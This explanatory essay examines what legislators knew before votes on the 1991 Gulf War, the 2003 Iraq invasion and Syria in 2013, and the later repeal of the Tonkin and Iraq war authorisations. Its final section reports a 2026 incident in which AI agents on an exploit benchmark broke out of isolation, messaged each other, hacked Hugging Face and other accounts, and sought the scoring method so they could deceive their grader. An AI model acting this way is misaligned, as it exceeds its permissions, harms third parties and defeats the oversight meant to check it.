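Members hardly disagreed about the facts or even the aim. Richard Gephardt, then the House majority leader, said the only debate was whether to "slowly strangle Saddam with sanctions" or to fight at once, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Excerpts From Congress Debate on Using Force*. Mitchell based his case for waiting on the administration's own evidence. William Webster, the CIA director, had testified in December about the damage to Iraq's economy. By Mitchell's account, the embargo had stopped more than 90 per cent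 of Iraq's imports and 97 per cent of its exports. The CIA expected the Iraqi air force to struggle to fly regular missions after three to six months, and Iraq's forces as a whole to be less ready for war after nine.

These figures showed that the embargo was hurting Iraq but couldn't show that it would make Saddam withdraw, and no secret document could have settled that question. John Warner, a Virginia Republican, replied that Saddam might leave without a fight if Congress stood with the president. Bob Dole, the Republican leader, asked whether Mitchell wanted to wait 30 days, 30 months or 30 years.

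On 12 January the Senate voted 53 to 46 against Mitchell's proposal to continue with sanctions (Voteview, *102nd Congress > Senate > Vote 1*). It then voted 52 to 47 to authorise force. The authorisation would have failed if three of the 52 had voted the other way. The margin in the House was wider.

The U.S. Congress' *Authorization for Use of Military Force Against Iraq Resolution* (1991) also set a condition. Before using force, Bush had to tell the leaders of both chambers that he had determined that the United States had tried all appropriate peaceful means and that they had not worked and would not work. The 2002 resolution had a weaker provision, which let the president report up to 48 hours after he had used force. The Los Angeles Times wrongly says that it had no such provision. In both cases the president made the determination himself, and Congress had no power to reject it.

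The extra time did not leave Congress with a free choice. By January, Bush had an army in the desert and a deadline five days away. The Council on Foreign Relations' *TWE Remembers* argues that presidents ask for a vote when they expect to win it, then pressure reluctant members by pointing to the dangers of refusing. It quotes Senator Arthur Vandenberg's complaint that crises never reach Congress until its discretion is "pathetically restricted". Bush later boasted that he hadn't needed permission from "some old goat in the United States Congress", and *TWE Remembers* argues that he would probably have gone to war even if the Senate had voted no.

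### The incubator testimony

Five months of debate did not protect members from false evidence. On 10 October 1990 a 15-year-old Kuwaiti girl, who gave only her first name, Nayirah, told the Congressional Human Rights Caucus, an informal group of members, that she had seen Iraqi soldiers take babies out of hospital incubators and leave them to die on the floor. Amnesty International later reported that 300 premature babies had died this way. Bush cited Amnesty's report in a letter to campus newspapers on 9 January, and six senators mentioned the story in speeches supporting the war, according to Democracy Now! (2003). Another count gives seven.

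After the war, Middle East Watch, a human rights group, spent 18 days visiting hospitals and interviewing dozens of doctors and nurses. It found nothing to confirm the story, and Amnesty reached a similar conclusion. In January 1992 John MacArthur, the publisher of Harper's Magazine, revealed that Nayirah was the daughter of Kuwait's ambassador to the United States. The public relations firm Hill and Knowlton had arranged her appearance as part of a campaign that cost about $10 million, according to MERIP's *The News Industry* (1992). The Kuwaiti government provided almost all the money.

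Kuwait stood by Nayirah. *Stories of Iraqi atrocities questioned* (Stars and Stripes, 1992) reported that a medical student had told the Associated Press he saw an Iraqi pull seven infants from incubators, though at a different hospital. But Nayirah later told investigators working for the Kuwaiti government that she had seen only one baby outside its incubator, for no more than a moment.

The story came from a foreign government, although Bush helped to spread it. The day before Nayirah testified, he said he didn't know how many of the Kuwaiti atrocity stories could be authenticated, but he repeated this one for months.

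Someone could have checked the incubator story before the vote. *Human Rights and Wrongs*, a 1991 essay in the London Review of Books, describes how a Middle East Watch researcher looked for a credible witness and had not found one by mid-January. Kuwaiti doctors and nurses in exile had told him that the incubators were still in place when they left, after the killings were supposed to have happened. The essayist complains that no other journalist questioned the story until the Iraqis had fled Kuwait at the end of February. Tom Lantos, the member of Congress who co-chaired the caucus, also knew who Nayirah's father was. That information might have made his colleagues more careful, but he said later that he had kept it quiet to protect her family and friends.

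It is possible but unlikely that the story decided the result, even though the resolution passed by only five votes and more than five senators cited the story. A senator who describes an atrocity in a speech for war has usually made up his mind already, and there is no sign that three of these senators, enough to defeat the resolution, would otherwise have voted no. They also had real atrocities to cite, because Iraqi troops had executed civilians and tortured members of the Kuwaiti resistance.

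### Iraqi troops on the Saudi border

Another disputed claim came from the executive itself. On 18 September 1990 the Pentagon said Iraq had built up its forces along the Saudi border to 360,000 men and 2,800 tanks. It said the forces were in defensive formations but could quickly attack, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iraq Beefs Up Its Troop Strength on Saudi Border* (1990).

Heller (1991), in *Public Doesn't Get Picture With Gulf Satellite Photos*, described how her newspaper, the St. Petersburg Times in Florida, had tested this. It bought two photographs, taken over Saudi Arabia and Kuwait on 11 and 13 September, from a Soviet commercial satellite agency and showed them to two specialists, one of whom had worked for the Defense Intelligence Agency. The specialists could easily make out American aircraft at an airfield in Saudi Arabia. In Kuwait they saw no tent cities, trenches or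 concentrations of tanks, and sand had blown across the roads to the border. Peter Zimmerman, the specialist who agreed to give his name, said he saw no sign of a force even a fifth as large as the administration claimed.

The specialists did not consider this proof. The camera could not pick up anything smaller than about five metres across, so it might have missed Iraqi troops who were camouflaged or spread out. Glare from the sand might also have hidden them, or the Soviet agency might have supplied an older picture. The Pentagon could have settled the matter by showing its own evidence, but it refused, saying it didn't want Saddam to learn what American intelligence could see.

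Heller's article appeared on 6 January, six days before the votes. Her regional newspaper had spent $3,120 on evidence that the responsible committee, House Armed Services, had not obtained in more than three months. Charles Bennett, the committee's second most senior Democrat, told her that he had heard testimony about the troops but had seen no photographs. The committee's staff said they had relied on what the administration told them.

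The size of the force mattered most in the autumn of 1990, when the administration used it to justify sending troops to Saudi Arabia, which Bush did without asking for a vote. By January members were deciding whether to expel Iraq from Kuwait, and for that they needed to know only that Iraq was there. Iraq had announced that it was annexing the country, and refugees and foreign hostages had described the occupation. A member could therefore disbelieve all of the Pentagon's claims about the border and Nayirah's about the hospital and still have good reasons to vote for the war. In 2002 the main argument for war depended on the intelligence about Iraq's weapons.

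### The Commons vote of March 2003

On 24 September 2002 the British government published a dossier setting out its case on Iraq's weapons, based on assessments by the Joint Intelligence Committee, a group of intelligence chiefs and senior officials. In the foreword the prime minister, Tony Blair, wrote that the intelligence had established "beyond doubt" that Saddam was still producing chemical and biological weapons. The Commons voted on the invasion nearly six months later, on 18 March 2003.

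By then MPs knew more than members of Congress had known in October. UN inspectors had returned to Iraq in November and found no stockpiles. On 7 March Mohamed ElBaradei, head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, told the Security Council that three months of inspections had produced no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. Robin Cook, a former foreign secretary, resigned from the cabinet the day before the vote and told the Commons that Iraq probably had no weapons of mass destruction as most people understood the term.

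MPs who had doubts could also express them without opposing war altogether, by voting for an amendment saying that the case for war had not yet been established. The amendment failed by 396 votes to 217, with 139 of Blair's Labour MPs voting for it. A similar amendment three weeks earlier had won 199 votes, so opposition had grown, but not by much. The Commons then approved the use of force by 412 to 149.

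The additional months therefore gave MPs better evidence, but there was still a large majority for war. One reason is that the inspectors' failure to find weapons could support either side. MPs who already believed Saddam was hiding them could conclude that he had hidden them well. British troops were also waiting in the Gulf, as American troops had been in January 1991, and losing the vote might have ended Blair's premiership. An MP who would have opposed the policy in September might well have hesitated to stop it two days before the invasion.

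An official inquiry led by John Chilcot, a retired civil servant, concluded in 2016 that the government had presented its judgments about the threat from Iraq's weapons with unjustified certainty. It said the Joint Intelligence Committee should have told Blair that the intelligence had not established "beyond doubt" that Iraq was producing chemical and biological weapons or still trying to build nuclear ones. It also found that nobody had properly challenged the assessments. It did not find that Blair's office had improperly influenced the text of the dossier. On these findings, Blair stated a judgment as a fact, as American officials had done in the CIA's white paper, and he may have believed it.

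Chilcot's Iraq Inquiry also records that Blair was saying in his defence in July 2004 that he had genuinely believed the stockpiles existed, but that Saddam had been a threat whether they did or not. If many MPs agreed that Saddam was a threat either way, a more cautious dossier would have lost Blair fewer votes than critics of the actual dossier suppose.

### Syria, August 2013

On 21 August 2013, videos began to appear of large numbers of people dying with symptoms of nerve gas poisoning in Ghouta, a group of suburbs outside Damascus. Britain's prime minister, David Cameron, recalled Parliament and asked it on 29 August to support a military response in principle.

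Cameron published two short documents before the debate, a summary of the government's legal position and a letter from the chairman of the Joint Intelligence Committee. The chairman wrote that a chemical attack had killed at least 350 people and that it was "highly likely" that the Syrian government was responsible. He also acknowledged a weakness in the case, that the committee could not say with confidence why the Syrian government would have launched an attack on that scale at that time. Cameron was much more candid with MPs than Blair had been in 2002. He told them that there was no certainty about who was responsible and that they would have to make a judgment.

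He lost anyway, by 285 votes to 272, although the motion would not have authorised an attack. Under its terms, UN inspectors would first have had a chance to report, and the Commons would have voted again before British forces took any direct part. Labour's amendment, which would have required compelling evidence that the Syrian government was responsible, also failed.

MPs on both sides brought up Iraq. Cameron acknowledged in his opening speech that it had damaged public trust, but argued that Syria was different. Ed Miliband, the Labour leader, wanted Parliament to learn from Iraq by looking at the evidence before it decided. Other MPs asked what a limited strike would achieve, whether it would be legal without UN approval, and how Britain would avoid being drawn into a civil war. Many of those worries also came partly from Iraq, so we can't work out how many votes Cameron lost because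 of it by counting the speeches that mentioned it.

The government's account turned out to be largely right. On 16 September the UN inspectors reported clear and convincing evidence that rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin had hit Ghouta, though they had no mandate to say who fired them. A separate UN commission of inquiry found early in 2014 that the attackers probably had access to the Syrian army's chemical weapons.

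Some MPs had doubted that the Syrian government was responsible, and they were probably wrong. They had learned from Iraq to distrust such claims, but this one was better founded. Posner and Vermeule worried about this outcome, in which a legislature disbelieves an executive that is telling the truth. But an MP could accept everything in the chairman's letter and still vote no because he expected the bombing to do more harm than good. The UN findings don't show that he was mistaken. The result also doesn't show that candour loses votes, because a prime minister who claimed certainty in 2013 might have done even worse.

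### Would Congress have refused in 2002?

When the Senate Intelligence Committee published its report in July 2004, Senator Jay Rockefeller said that Congress would not have authorised the Iraq war if it had known at the time of the vote what it had since learned, according to Democracy Now!'s *Senate* (2004).

His colleagues gave mixed answers when the Los Angeles Times collected their views that month. Rockefeller said he would have voted no himself. Dianne Feinstein said accurate intelligence would have changed her vote, and John Breaux of Louisiana said he would "likely" have voted no, because the weapons had been his main reason for supporting a war without broad international backing. Gordon Smith, the Oregon Republican, said the decision would have been "a much closer call". Richard Lugar would still have voted yes, John McCain probably would have, and George Voinovich of Ohio had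 no regrets. John Kerry and John Edwards, soon to be the Democratic candidates for president and vice president, did not regret their votes either, but they blamed Bush for how he had handled the war.

Susan Collins, a Republican from Maine, said that her vote had rested heavily on the evidence about weapons, and that she was "deeply troubled" to learn it was wrong. She would still have supported removing Saddam, because she considered him a threat to the region and to American interests. A senator who relied on a false claim may find another reason for the same vote after learning that the claim was wrong.

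To defeat the resolution in the Senate, 28 of the 77 senators who voted for it would have had to switch, since Vice President Dick Cheney would presumably have broken a tie in its favour. If only Rockefeller, Feinstein and Breaux had switched, it would have passed by 74 to 26. Only 29 Democrats voted yes, so without Republican switches nearly all of them, including Kerry and Edwards, would have had to change sides. The House could also have stopped the resolution, but only if 82 of the 296 members who voted for it had voted no.

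These interviews are weak evidence for either side. The senators were answering a hypothetical question in an election year, with American soldiers dying in Iraq. Democrats had a reason to say that Bush had misled them, and Republicans had a reason to say that the war was right anyway. Some senators declined to answer. Edwards changed his answer within about a year, writing in 2005 that his vote had been wrong.

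Rockefeller's claim also assumes knowledge that nobody could have given Congress before the invasion. In October 2002, honest officials could at most have told members that Iraq probably had the weapons, and shared the doubts and dissents in the National Intelligence Estimate. Few senators read that document in full, and those who did voted both ways. A public version that included the dissents would have reached many more members, as well as the voters they feared. It might have persuaded some uneasy members to vote no, but it would hardly have changed the votes of Collins and McCain, who said they would have voted the same way even if Iraq had no weapons at all.

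More time would have helped only if somebody had used it to look for new evidence. The Senate committee found, according to the Iraq Inquiry's summary, that the intelligence agencies did not use their formal procedures for challenging their own assumptions, so they might have spent another six months repeating the same mistake. The UN inspectors were better placed to find new evidence because they could visit the sites. If the Senate had adopted Carl Levin's amendment, which made the use of force depend on a new UN resolution, Congress might have made its decision in March 2003, with ElBaradei's findings available. The Commons voted for war by a wide margin at that point, but Congress might have been harder to persuade after hearing that the nuclear evidence had been discredited.

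Congress would probably still have authorised the war in 2002 if officials had been candid about their doubts, but by a smaller margin. It might also have given Bush less authority. Durbin's proposal to limit part of the authority to an imminent threat fell about 20 votes short, and better information could more plausibly have won those votes than caused the 28 defections needed to defeat the resolution.

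## What did repealing the Tonkin resolution change?

Congress repealed the Tonkin resolution in January 1971, but American forces stayed in Vietnam for two more years. President Richard Nixon said he did not need the resolution, Congress kept paying for the war, and the courts declined to stop it. The repeal did prevent later presidents from using the resolution for some other purpose. By contrast, Congress left the 2002 Iraq authorisation in force for 23 years, and two presidents cited it for military action against targets that few members had in mind when they voted.

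### What the Foreign Relations Committee found out

Lyndon Johnson used the resolution to send combat troops to South Vietnam in early 1965. More than 150,000 were there by the end of the year, and more than 530,000 by 1968. J. William Fulbright, who had assured the Senate that Johnson did not intend to expand the war, turned against the war himself. His Foreign Relations Committee began televised hearings on Vietnam in 1966, and its staff later reexamined the events of August 1964. According to the Senate Historical Office, the committee learned that Captain Herrick had sent a cable doubting the second attack, and that officials had drafted a resolution months beforehand.

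The committee's staff worked from the Defense Department's own records, so the committee still depended on the executive for evidence. *Gulf of Tonkin, The 1964 Incidents* (1968), the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's transcript of Robert McNamara's testimony on 20 February 1968, opens with an argument about documents. In January Fulbright had asked for a Pentagon study of how commanders had handled the incident, and McNamara had refused. He told the senators they could have any raw material they wanted, but that the study's author had not seen all the relevant information and had never questioned him or General Wheeler. Fulbright had refused in turn to let McNamara see the committee staff's study. Senator Albert Gore of Tennessee suggested that the two sides exchange them.

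McNamara's objection to the Pentagon study was reasonable, but he could have handed over the study and explained its flaws. Instead, the department under investigation decided which analysis of its own conduct was good enough to give the investigators. The committee was also divided. Frank Lausche of Ohio, a former judge, complained that the staff had relied partly on unnamed people, which he said he could not accept as proof.

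McNamara maintained that both attacks had taken place. According to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the hearing, he gave the committee his prepared statement an hour beforehand and released it to the press the next day without the committee's approval. The public could read his testimony by 24 February. Clemson University's *Vietnam War Bibliography* calls the transcript "astonishingly close to being complete", given how sensitive the subject was. But the committee never published a final report on its investigation.

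Much of what the senators said to one another remained secret for 42 years. In July 2010 the committee, then under John Kerry, released more than 1,000 pages of testimony and transcripts, according to PBS NewsHour's *Declassified Testimony Reveals Regrets in Senate Over Vietnam War Support* (2010). CBS News' *Vietnam War Era Docs Still Resonate Today* reports that the senators had complained bitterly about misleading information from Johnson's administration and had argued over how much of the truth to tell the public. Fulbright said he felt "a very deep moral responsibility" for having misled the Senate and the country. The Federation of American Scientists' *1968 Senate Sessions on Foreign Relations Declassified* quotes Gore as saying that the consequences would be very great if Congress had been "misled by pretext into a war in which thousands of young men have died".

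Gore said "if" because the committee had not settled the question. By 1968 senators knew about the raids on North Vietnam's coast and about Herrick's doubts, but not about the NSA's mistranslation, which the agency did not disclose until 2005. So when the Senate voted for repeal in 1970, many members felt that Johnson had misused the resolution, but nobody had shown them that the attack of 4 August never happened.

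### Why a supporter of Nixon proposed the repeal

Nixon announced the first troop withdrawals in June 1969. On 30 April 1970 he announced that American troops were attacking North Vietnamese bases in Cambodia. Senators were working on a foreign military sales bill, and they spent the following weeks debating how far to restrict him. Robert Dole, a Kansas Republican who supported Nixon, proposed an amendment to the bill that would repeal the Tonkin resolution.

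Dole told the Senate on 22 June that the resolution belonged to an earlier administration that had wanted to escalate, while Nixon was reducing the American role and had never relied on it. He said some people had read it as a limited response to one incident and others as practically a declaration of war, and that a future government might find another harmful reading if it remained law. He also thought Congress could regain some influence over foreign policy by repealing it.

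These were fair arguments, and Nixon could accept them without giving up anything he claimed to need. Repeal may even have helped him. If his party supported it and the fighting continued, his claim that he had never needed the resolution would look stronger.

The Senate approved the repeal on 24 June by 81 votes to 10. Both senators who were angry at Johnson and senators who trusted Nixon could vote for it. The Press's *Tonkin Resolution Repealed* (1970), a Reuters dispatch, called the vote mainly symbolic. It also described a proposal by George McGovern and Mark Hatfield to withdraw all American forces from Vietnam by mid-1971. Nixon's supporters were threatening to force an early vote on the proposal because they expected to defeat it. The Senate rejected the proposal in September by 55 to 39. Many senators were willing to repeal the law under which Johnson had sent the troops, but not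 to set a date for bringing them home.

The Senate voted for repeal a second time during that Congress, and the House agreed to it early in January 1971, according to ProQuest's *Ninety-First Congress*. Nixon signed the repeal on 12 January as part of the Foreign Military Sales Act. Congress could have ended the resolution without the president, but it used an ordinary bill that Nixon could have vetoed.

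### Why the war continued

Nixon's supporters in the Senate said he was using his constitutional power as commander in chief to protect troops who were already in Vietnam when he took office. Repeal could not weaken this argument, because the argument did not depend on how the troops had got there. Johnson had used the resolution to send them, but their presence now gave Nixon a separate reason to keep fighting. In December 1970, 335,000 American troops were still in Vietnam, down from 474,000 a year earlier.

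The obvious objection to this argument was that a president could protect the troops by bringing them home, without attacking Cambodia. Nixon answered that he had to withdraw gradually while the South Vietnamese army learned to take over, and that enemy bases across the border threatened this process. Congress could have overruled him by refusing to pay for the war, but it continued to fund it until the last American forces withdrew in March 1973.

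In June 1973 Congress voted to ban spending on military operations in Vietnam, Laos and Cambodia. American aircraft were still bombing Cambodia that summer, and they stopped in August, when the money ran out. The ban therefore ended a military operation, which the 1971 repeal had not done. Task & Purpose's *As Congress tries to claw back power, the president can still* (2025) cites the ban as evidence that Congress cannot or will not stop a war once it has begun, since the ban came nearly five months after a ceasefire. The ban did come very late, but this reading is a little unfair given its effect in Cambodia.

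### What the courts decided

Several people sued Melvin Laird, Nixon's secretary of defence, asking the courts to rule that the war was illegal because Congress had never declared it.

In *Orlando v. Laird*, two soldiers challenged their orders to go to Vietnam. The federal appeals court in New York ruled against them in April 1971, three months after the repeal. It held that a long, large war required some joint action by Congress and the president, and that judges could check whether there had been any. The court found ample evidence of joint action, since Congress had passed the Tonkin resolution, voted billions of dollars for the war and extended the draft. It treated the need for a formal declaration of war as a political question, meaning one that judges should leave to the elected branches. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

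A draftee named Ernest DaCosta argued that the repeal had removed the war's legal basis. Later in 1971, in *DaCosta v. Laird*, the same court disagreed. Congress was still supplying money and men while Nixon withdrew troops, and the court said the two branches could decide between them how to wind the war down. It added that a president who was escalating the war might need further support from Congress.

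Nixon appeared to escalate the war in May 1972, when he mined North Vietnam's harbours and increased the bombing. DaCosta sued again. The court dismissed his case in 1973, saying that judges could not tell whether the mining was an escalation or a way of ending the war sooner. It therefore did not enforce the limit it had suggested two years earlier.

The most sceptical ruling came in *Mitchell v. Laird*, which thirteen members of the House brought. In March 1973 the federal appeals court in Washington rejected the idea that voting for money or for the draft proves that a member approves of a war, because the member may only want to supply soldiers already in danger. But the court declined to judge whether Nixon was ending the war properly, so the members lost.

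The Washington court's account of funding votes is more realistic. If Congress had cut off money suddenly in 1971, members would have been accused of abandoning troops in the field. But in practice, the New York court's reasoning let the government rely on the annual budget in place of the repealed resolution, so any member who wanted the repeal to have legal force had to vote against the money too.

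Congress tried to prevent a repetition by passing the War Powers Resolution over Nixon's veto in 1973. "If we could rely on the good faith of the Executive," Fulbright said during the debate, "we would not need the bill." The resolution requires presidents to consult Congress and to report when they send forces into hostilities, but its effect, according to the Senate Historical Office, depends on Congress's willingness to enforce it.

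### How presidents used the 2002 Iraq authorisation

Dole had warned that a future government might misuse a law everyone considered obsolete. Congress repealed the Tonkin resolution before that could happen, so nobody can say whether he was right about it, but his warning proved accurate for the 2002 Iraq authorisation.

The 2002 law let the president defend the United States against "the continuing threat posed by Iraq". American troops overthrew Saddam Hussein in 2003 and left at the end of 2011. In 2014 Barack Obama cited the law, along with the 2001 authorisation against those responsible for the September 11 attacks, when he began bombing the Islamic State group in Iraq and Syria. In January 2020 Donald Trump cited it for the drone strike that killed Qassem Soleimani, an Iranian general, in Baghdad. Trump's administration argued that the law had always covered terrorist threats from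 Iraq as well as the threat from Saddam's government.

That reading is hard to reconcile with the 2002 debate, which was mostly about Saddam's weapons. By 2020 Saddam was dead and members had known for more than fifteen years that the weapons did not exist, but the president's powers under the law did not depend on either fact. Trump also claimed constitutional authority to kill Soleimani, so he might well have ordered the strike without the law, though with a weaker legal case.

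The House voted to repeal the 2002 law in 2019 as part of the annual defence bill, but negotiators removed the provision before the bill passed. According to Roll Call, the House voted for repeal again in 2020, 2021 and 2022. The 2020 vote followed Soleimani's death, but Trump opposed repeal and the Republican Senate did not take it up. In March 2023 a Democratic Senate passed a bill to repeal both Iraq authorisations, but by then Republicans controlled the House and the bill went no further. Each chamber had supported repeal, but in different Congresses, and a bill dies when the Congress considering it ends.

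### The vote of October 2025

In September 2025 the House put the repeal of both Iraq laws into its version of the defence bill, and on 9 October the Senate did the same. Accounts of the Senate's vote differ. The American Society of International Law reports that the amendment passed by 77 to 20, while Roll Call says it passed by unanimous consent. The Associated Press reported in Newsday (2025) that it passed by voice vote, in which members call out "aye" or "no" and nobody records their names.

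The Congressional Record (2025), which prints the proceedings in full, confirms the Associated Press's account. Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, introduced the amendment for himself and Tim Kaine, a Virginia Democrat. Roger Wicker of Mississippi, the Republican managing the bill, said that he intended to vote against it and that keeping the authorisation would help assure "continued success", but that he could see "how the wind is blowing". He asked for unanimous consent to drop a requirement that the amendment receive 60 votes, and no senator objected. The Senate then adopted the amendment by voice vote. Roll Call has apparently confused the agreement about the 60 votes with the vote on the amendment.

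The 77 to 20 vote later that day was on the entire defence bill, so it is weak evidence of what senators thought of the repeal. Wicker, who opposed the repeal, voted for the bill. Chris Van Hollen of Maryland voted against it, citing Trump's use of the National Guard in American cities and his missile strikes on boats in international waters. On 17 December the Senate passed the final version of the bill, also by 77 to 20 (Senate Republican Leader, 2025).

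Young's argument for repeal resembled Dole's. He told the Senate that Iraq had become a partner and that the Defense Department had assured Congress that operations could continue without the two laws. He said the repeal would not affect the 2001 authorisation, which he called critical. In a statement published by Senator Tim Kaine's office when the repeal became law, Young called it "legislative hygiene" but also said that leaving the laws in force risked their misuse. Trump, who in his first term had threatened to veto a repeal of the 2002 law, signed this one on 18 December without commenting on it publicly. The White House's *Congressional Bill S. 1071 Signed into Law* (2025) summarises the act without mentioning Iraq.

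### What repeal removes and what it leaves

Both repeals passed easily after the executive said it did not need the laws. That makes them poor evidence that Congress can take a power away from a president who wants to keep it. In 2020, when Trump wanted to keep the 2002 law, repeal failed.

| Authorisation | Signed | Repeal signed | Time in force | State of the war at repeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
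| Tonkin resolution | 10 August 1964 | 12 January 1971 | 6 years 5 months | 335,000 US troops in Vietnam a month earlier |
| Gulf War authorisation | 14 January 1991 | 18 December 2025 | 34 years 11 months | Over since 1991 |
| Iraq authorisation | 16 October 2002 | 18 December 2025 | 23 years 2 months | Over since 2011, by Kaine's account |

Exposing a false account did not lead quickly to repeal. The Tonkin resolution ended nearly three years after McNamara's testimony of February 1968. Congress took more than 21 years to repeal the 2002 Iraq law after the Senate Intelligence Committee reported in July 2004 that the case against Iraq was wrong. The difference probably had more to do with the wars than with the evidence. In 1970 thousands of Americans were still dying in Vietnam each year, which gave senators strong reasons to dissociate themselves from the resolution. Once the troops had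 left Iraq, few voters cared whether the 2002 law was still in force, and members had little to gain by spending time on it. An expiry date in the original law would have ended it without further action by Congress.

Experts disagree about how much the 2025 repeal achieved. The American Society of International Law wrote that, once it became law, any future military action in Iraq would require a new and specific authorisation from Congress. That is too strong, because the 2001 authorisation remains in force, and presidents of both parties have used it against the Islamic State in Iraq, Syria and Libya. Presidents also claim constitutional power to use force in self-defence. Task & Purpose predicted that the repeal would change nothing about a president's ability to send troops into combat. That is close to the truth for operations already under way in 2025, but the repeal removed a law that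 two presidents had stretched, so a president who wants to attack an Iranian official in Iraq now has one fewer legal argument for doing so.

Congress has found it much harder to restrain military action for which the president cites no authorisation. In September 2025 American forces began destroying boats suspected of carrying drugs in the Caribbean, and later in the Pacific. The Trump administration told Congress in October that it considered the country to be in an "armed conflict" with drug cartels, some of which it had designated as terrorist organisations. On 8 October the Senate voted 51 to 48 against taking up a measure to stop the boat strikes, a day before it repealed the Iraq laws by voice vote. A senator had argued in the chamber on 8 October that a president who goes to war without Congress asks people to risk their lives "with no national consensus", according to the Congressional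 Record. By late December the Senate had also blocked a measure against strikes on Venezuela, and the House had rejected two similar resolutions.

Kaine told Roll Call that the Senate would pass the Venezuela measure 97 to 3 on a secret ballot, if members weren't afraid of alienating Trump. He sponsored the measure and had good reason to exaggerate its support, and the figure is hardly credible. But the fear he described is similar to the pressure members felt before the 2002 Iraq vote. Voting to repeal the Iraq laws carried little risk, because Trump did not object and nobody's vote on the amendment was recorded. Voting against the boat strikes meant opposing him on the record over something he was doing at the time. Even if the measure had passed both chambers, he could have vetoed it, and overriding him would have taken two-thirds of each chamber.

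## What did Congress know about the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident when a shutdown bill was introduced?

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, said that its AI models had broken out of a test and into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two days later Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a bill to deal with AI emergencies. The AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) would let the government order a company to shut down an AI system.

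When the bill was introduced, the only public information available to members was a notice from Hugging Face and one preliminary post from OpenAI, though they may also have had private briefings. The public did not learn until 26 August that about 700 AI agents had joined the attack, or that OpenAI staff had noticed warning signs in May. Congress had not passed the bill by the end of November.

### The attack and how OpenAI found it

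An AI agent is a model that works on a task by itself, running commands and choosing its next step. In early July OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can exploit security flaws in software. The company had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and it meant to isolate the agents from the internet and from one another. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and agents that got stuck on these began looking for ways to cheat.

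According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, the events that led to the attack began on 8 July, when agents got onto the internet and started leaving messages for each other. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, ran commands on dozens of its servers, and downloaded some private data and four private code repositories. Hugging Face cut them off on 13 July and published its notice on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe.

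On 19 July a security alert at OpenAI flagged unusual activity on the company's own systems. On 20 July, a week after the attack on Hugging Face had ended, OpenAI's investigators connected the activity with that attack. The company told the public on 21 July.

### The first account and the later ones

OpenAI (2026) called its post of 21 July preliminary and promised to publish more after finishing its investigation. The post did not include the number of agents or the dates of the intrusion. The fullest later accounts, both published on 26 August, are OpenAI's technical report and *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). The second gives the results of an outside inquiry by the non-profit research groups METR and Redwood Research.

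| | OpenAI, 21 July | Reports of 26 August |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | No number | About 1,200 exchanged messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack |
| Models | GPT-5.6 Sol and a "more capable pre-release model" | About 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model, about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Duration | No dates | Attack on Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July; unauthorised messages from May; activity on OpenAI's systems until 19 July |
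| Motive | To get the test's answers | Mainly to learn how the test was scored, according to the outside inquiry |
| Others affected | None named | Accounts at other online services, and a customer of the cloud company Modal |

Hundreds of agents took part in the attack. They divided up the work, assigned each other tasks and passed on what they had found. Wijk and colleagues counted more than 70,000 messages and files. Some agents noted in their written reasoning that the attack went beyond their assigned task, but joined it anyway. A reader of the first post could have pictured one or two very capable programs, which would have been a different kind of event.

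The accounts of the motive are harder to reconcile. OpenAI wrote in July that the models had gone to extreme lengths to find solutions to the test. But Wijk and colleagues found that, within hours of setting up their message board, agents had worked out how to produce the correct answers. The agents' reasoning shows that they expected the scoring software to check the record of each run and reject any answer obtained by cheating, so they went into Hugging Face mainly for clues about the scoring. OpenAI's version of the test made no such check.

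OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary published the same day as the reports, still describes looking up solutions as a primary driver of the attack. It also says that worries about scoring kept many agents attacking Hugging Face days after they had the right answer. The outside researchers' explanation fits this behaviour better, since an agent seeking only the answer could have stopped. Their explanation is also more troubling for anyone supervising such systems, because the agents were working out how to deceive whatever was checking them.

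OpenAI disclosed other victims in stages. On 28 July it said that agents had used exposed passwords or keys to get into four accounts on four other services during the incident, and a few more during other tests. In August it added that the agents had taken over a Modal customer's application and launched part of the attack from it. Modal said that its own platform was not compromised. OpenAI also disclosed that on 19 July agents had gained administrator control of one of its research clusters, which it had left out of its 21 July post.

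### Warnings before July

The largest omission from the first account was the two months before the attack. According to OpenAI's technical report, an agent in a training run left a note for other agents on 12 May, asking for a missing file. By 26 May agents had reached the internet without permission, and around then an internal team noticed both the messages and the internet access. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, which staff traced to an ExploitGym run whose agents were leaving each other messages. The people on call advised that the run did not need to stop.

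A shared service in the test environment broke down under the agents' activity on 4 July. The next day staff found that someone had taken administrator control of it, and they took it offline. OpenAI made repairs and resumed the tests on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet a day later.

OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand at the time what the messages between agents meant, and it concedes that some early signals could have led it to act sooner. Several employees had seen part of what the agents were doing, but nobody had connected these observations. The Indian Express therefore slightly overstates the case when it reports that the agents operated for two months without anyone realising what they were doing.

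On 21 July OpenAI told the public that its tests ran in a "highly isolated environment". A member of Congress who read this would have concluded that sound defences had failed once, against an exceptionally capable model. But there had already been a serious breach of the same environment on 5 July. The people who wrote the post may not have known about the first messages in May, or may not yet have seen the connection. Leaving out the July breach is harder to excuse, because OpenAI's own incident responders had investigated it. There is no evidence that OpenAI meant to deceive anyone, but the description was misleading without that history.

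### What members could find out by 23 July

When Lieu and Moran introduced the bill, they had little information about the incident beyond OpenAI's post. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions about the incident at a round table that day, saying the company was still investigating. The next day, OpenAI promised a technical report but gave no date. Hugging Face published its own 23-page report the following week, Fortune also reported.

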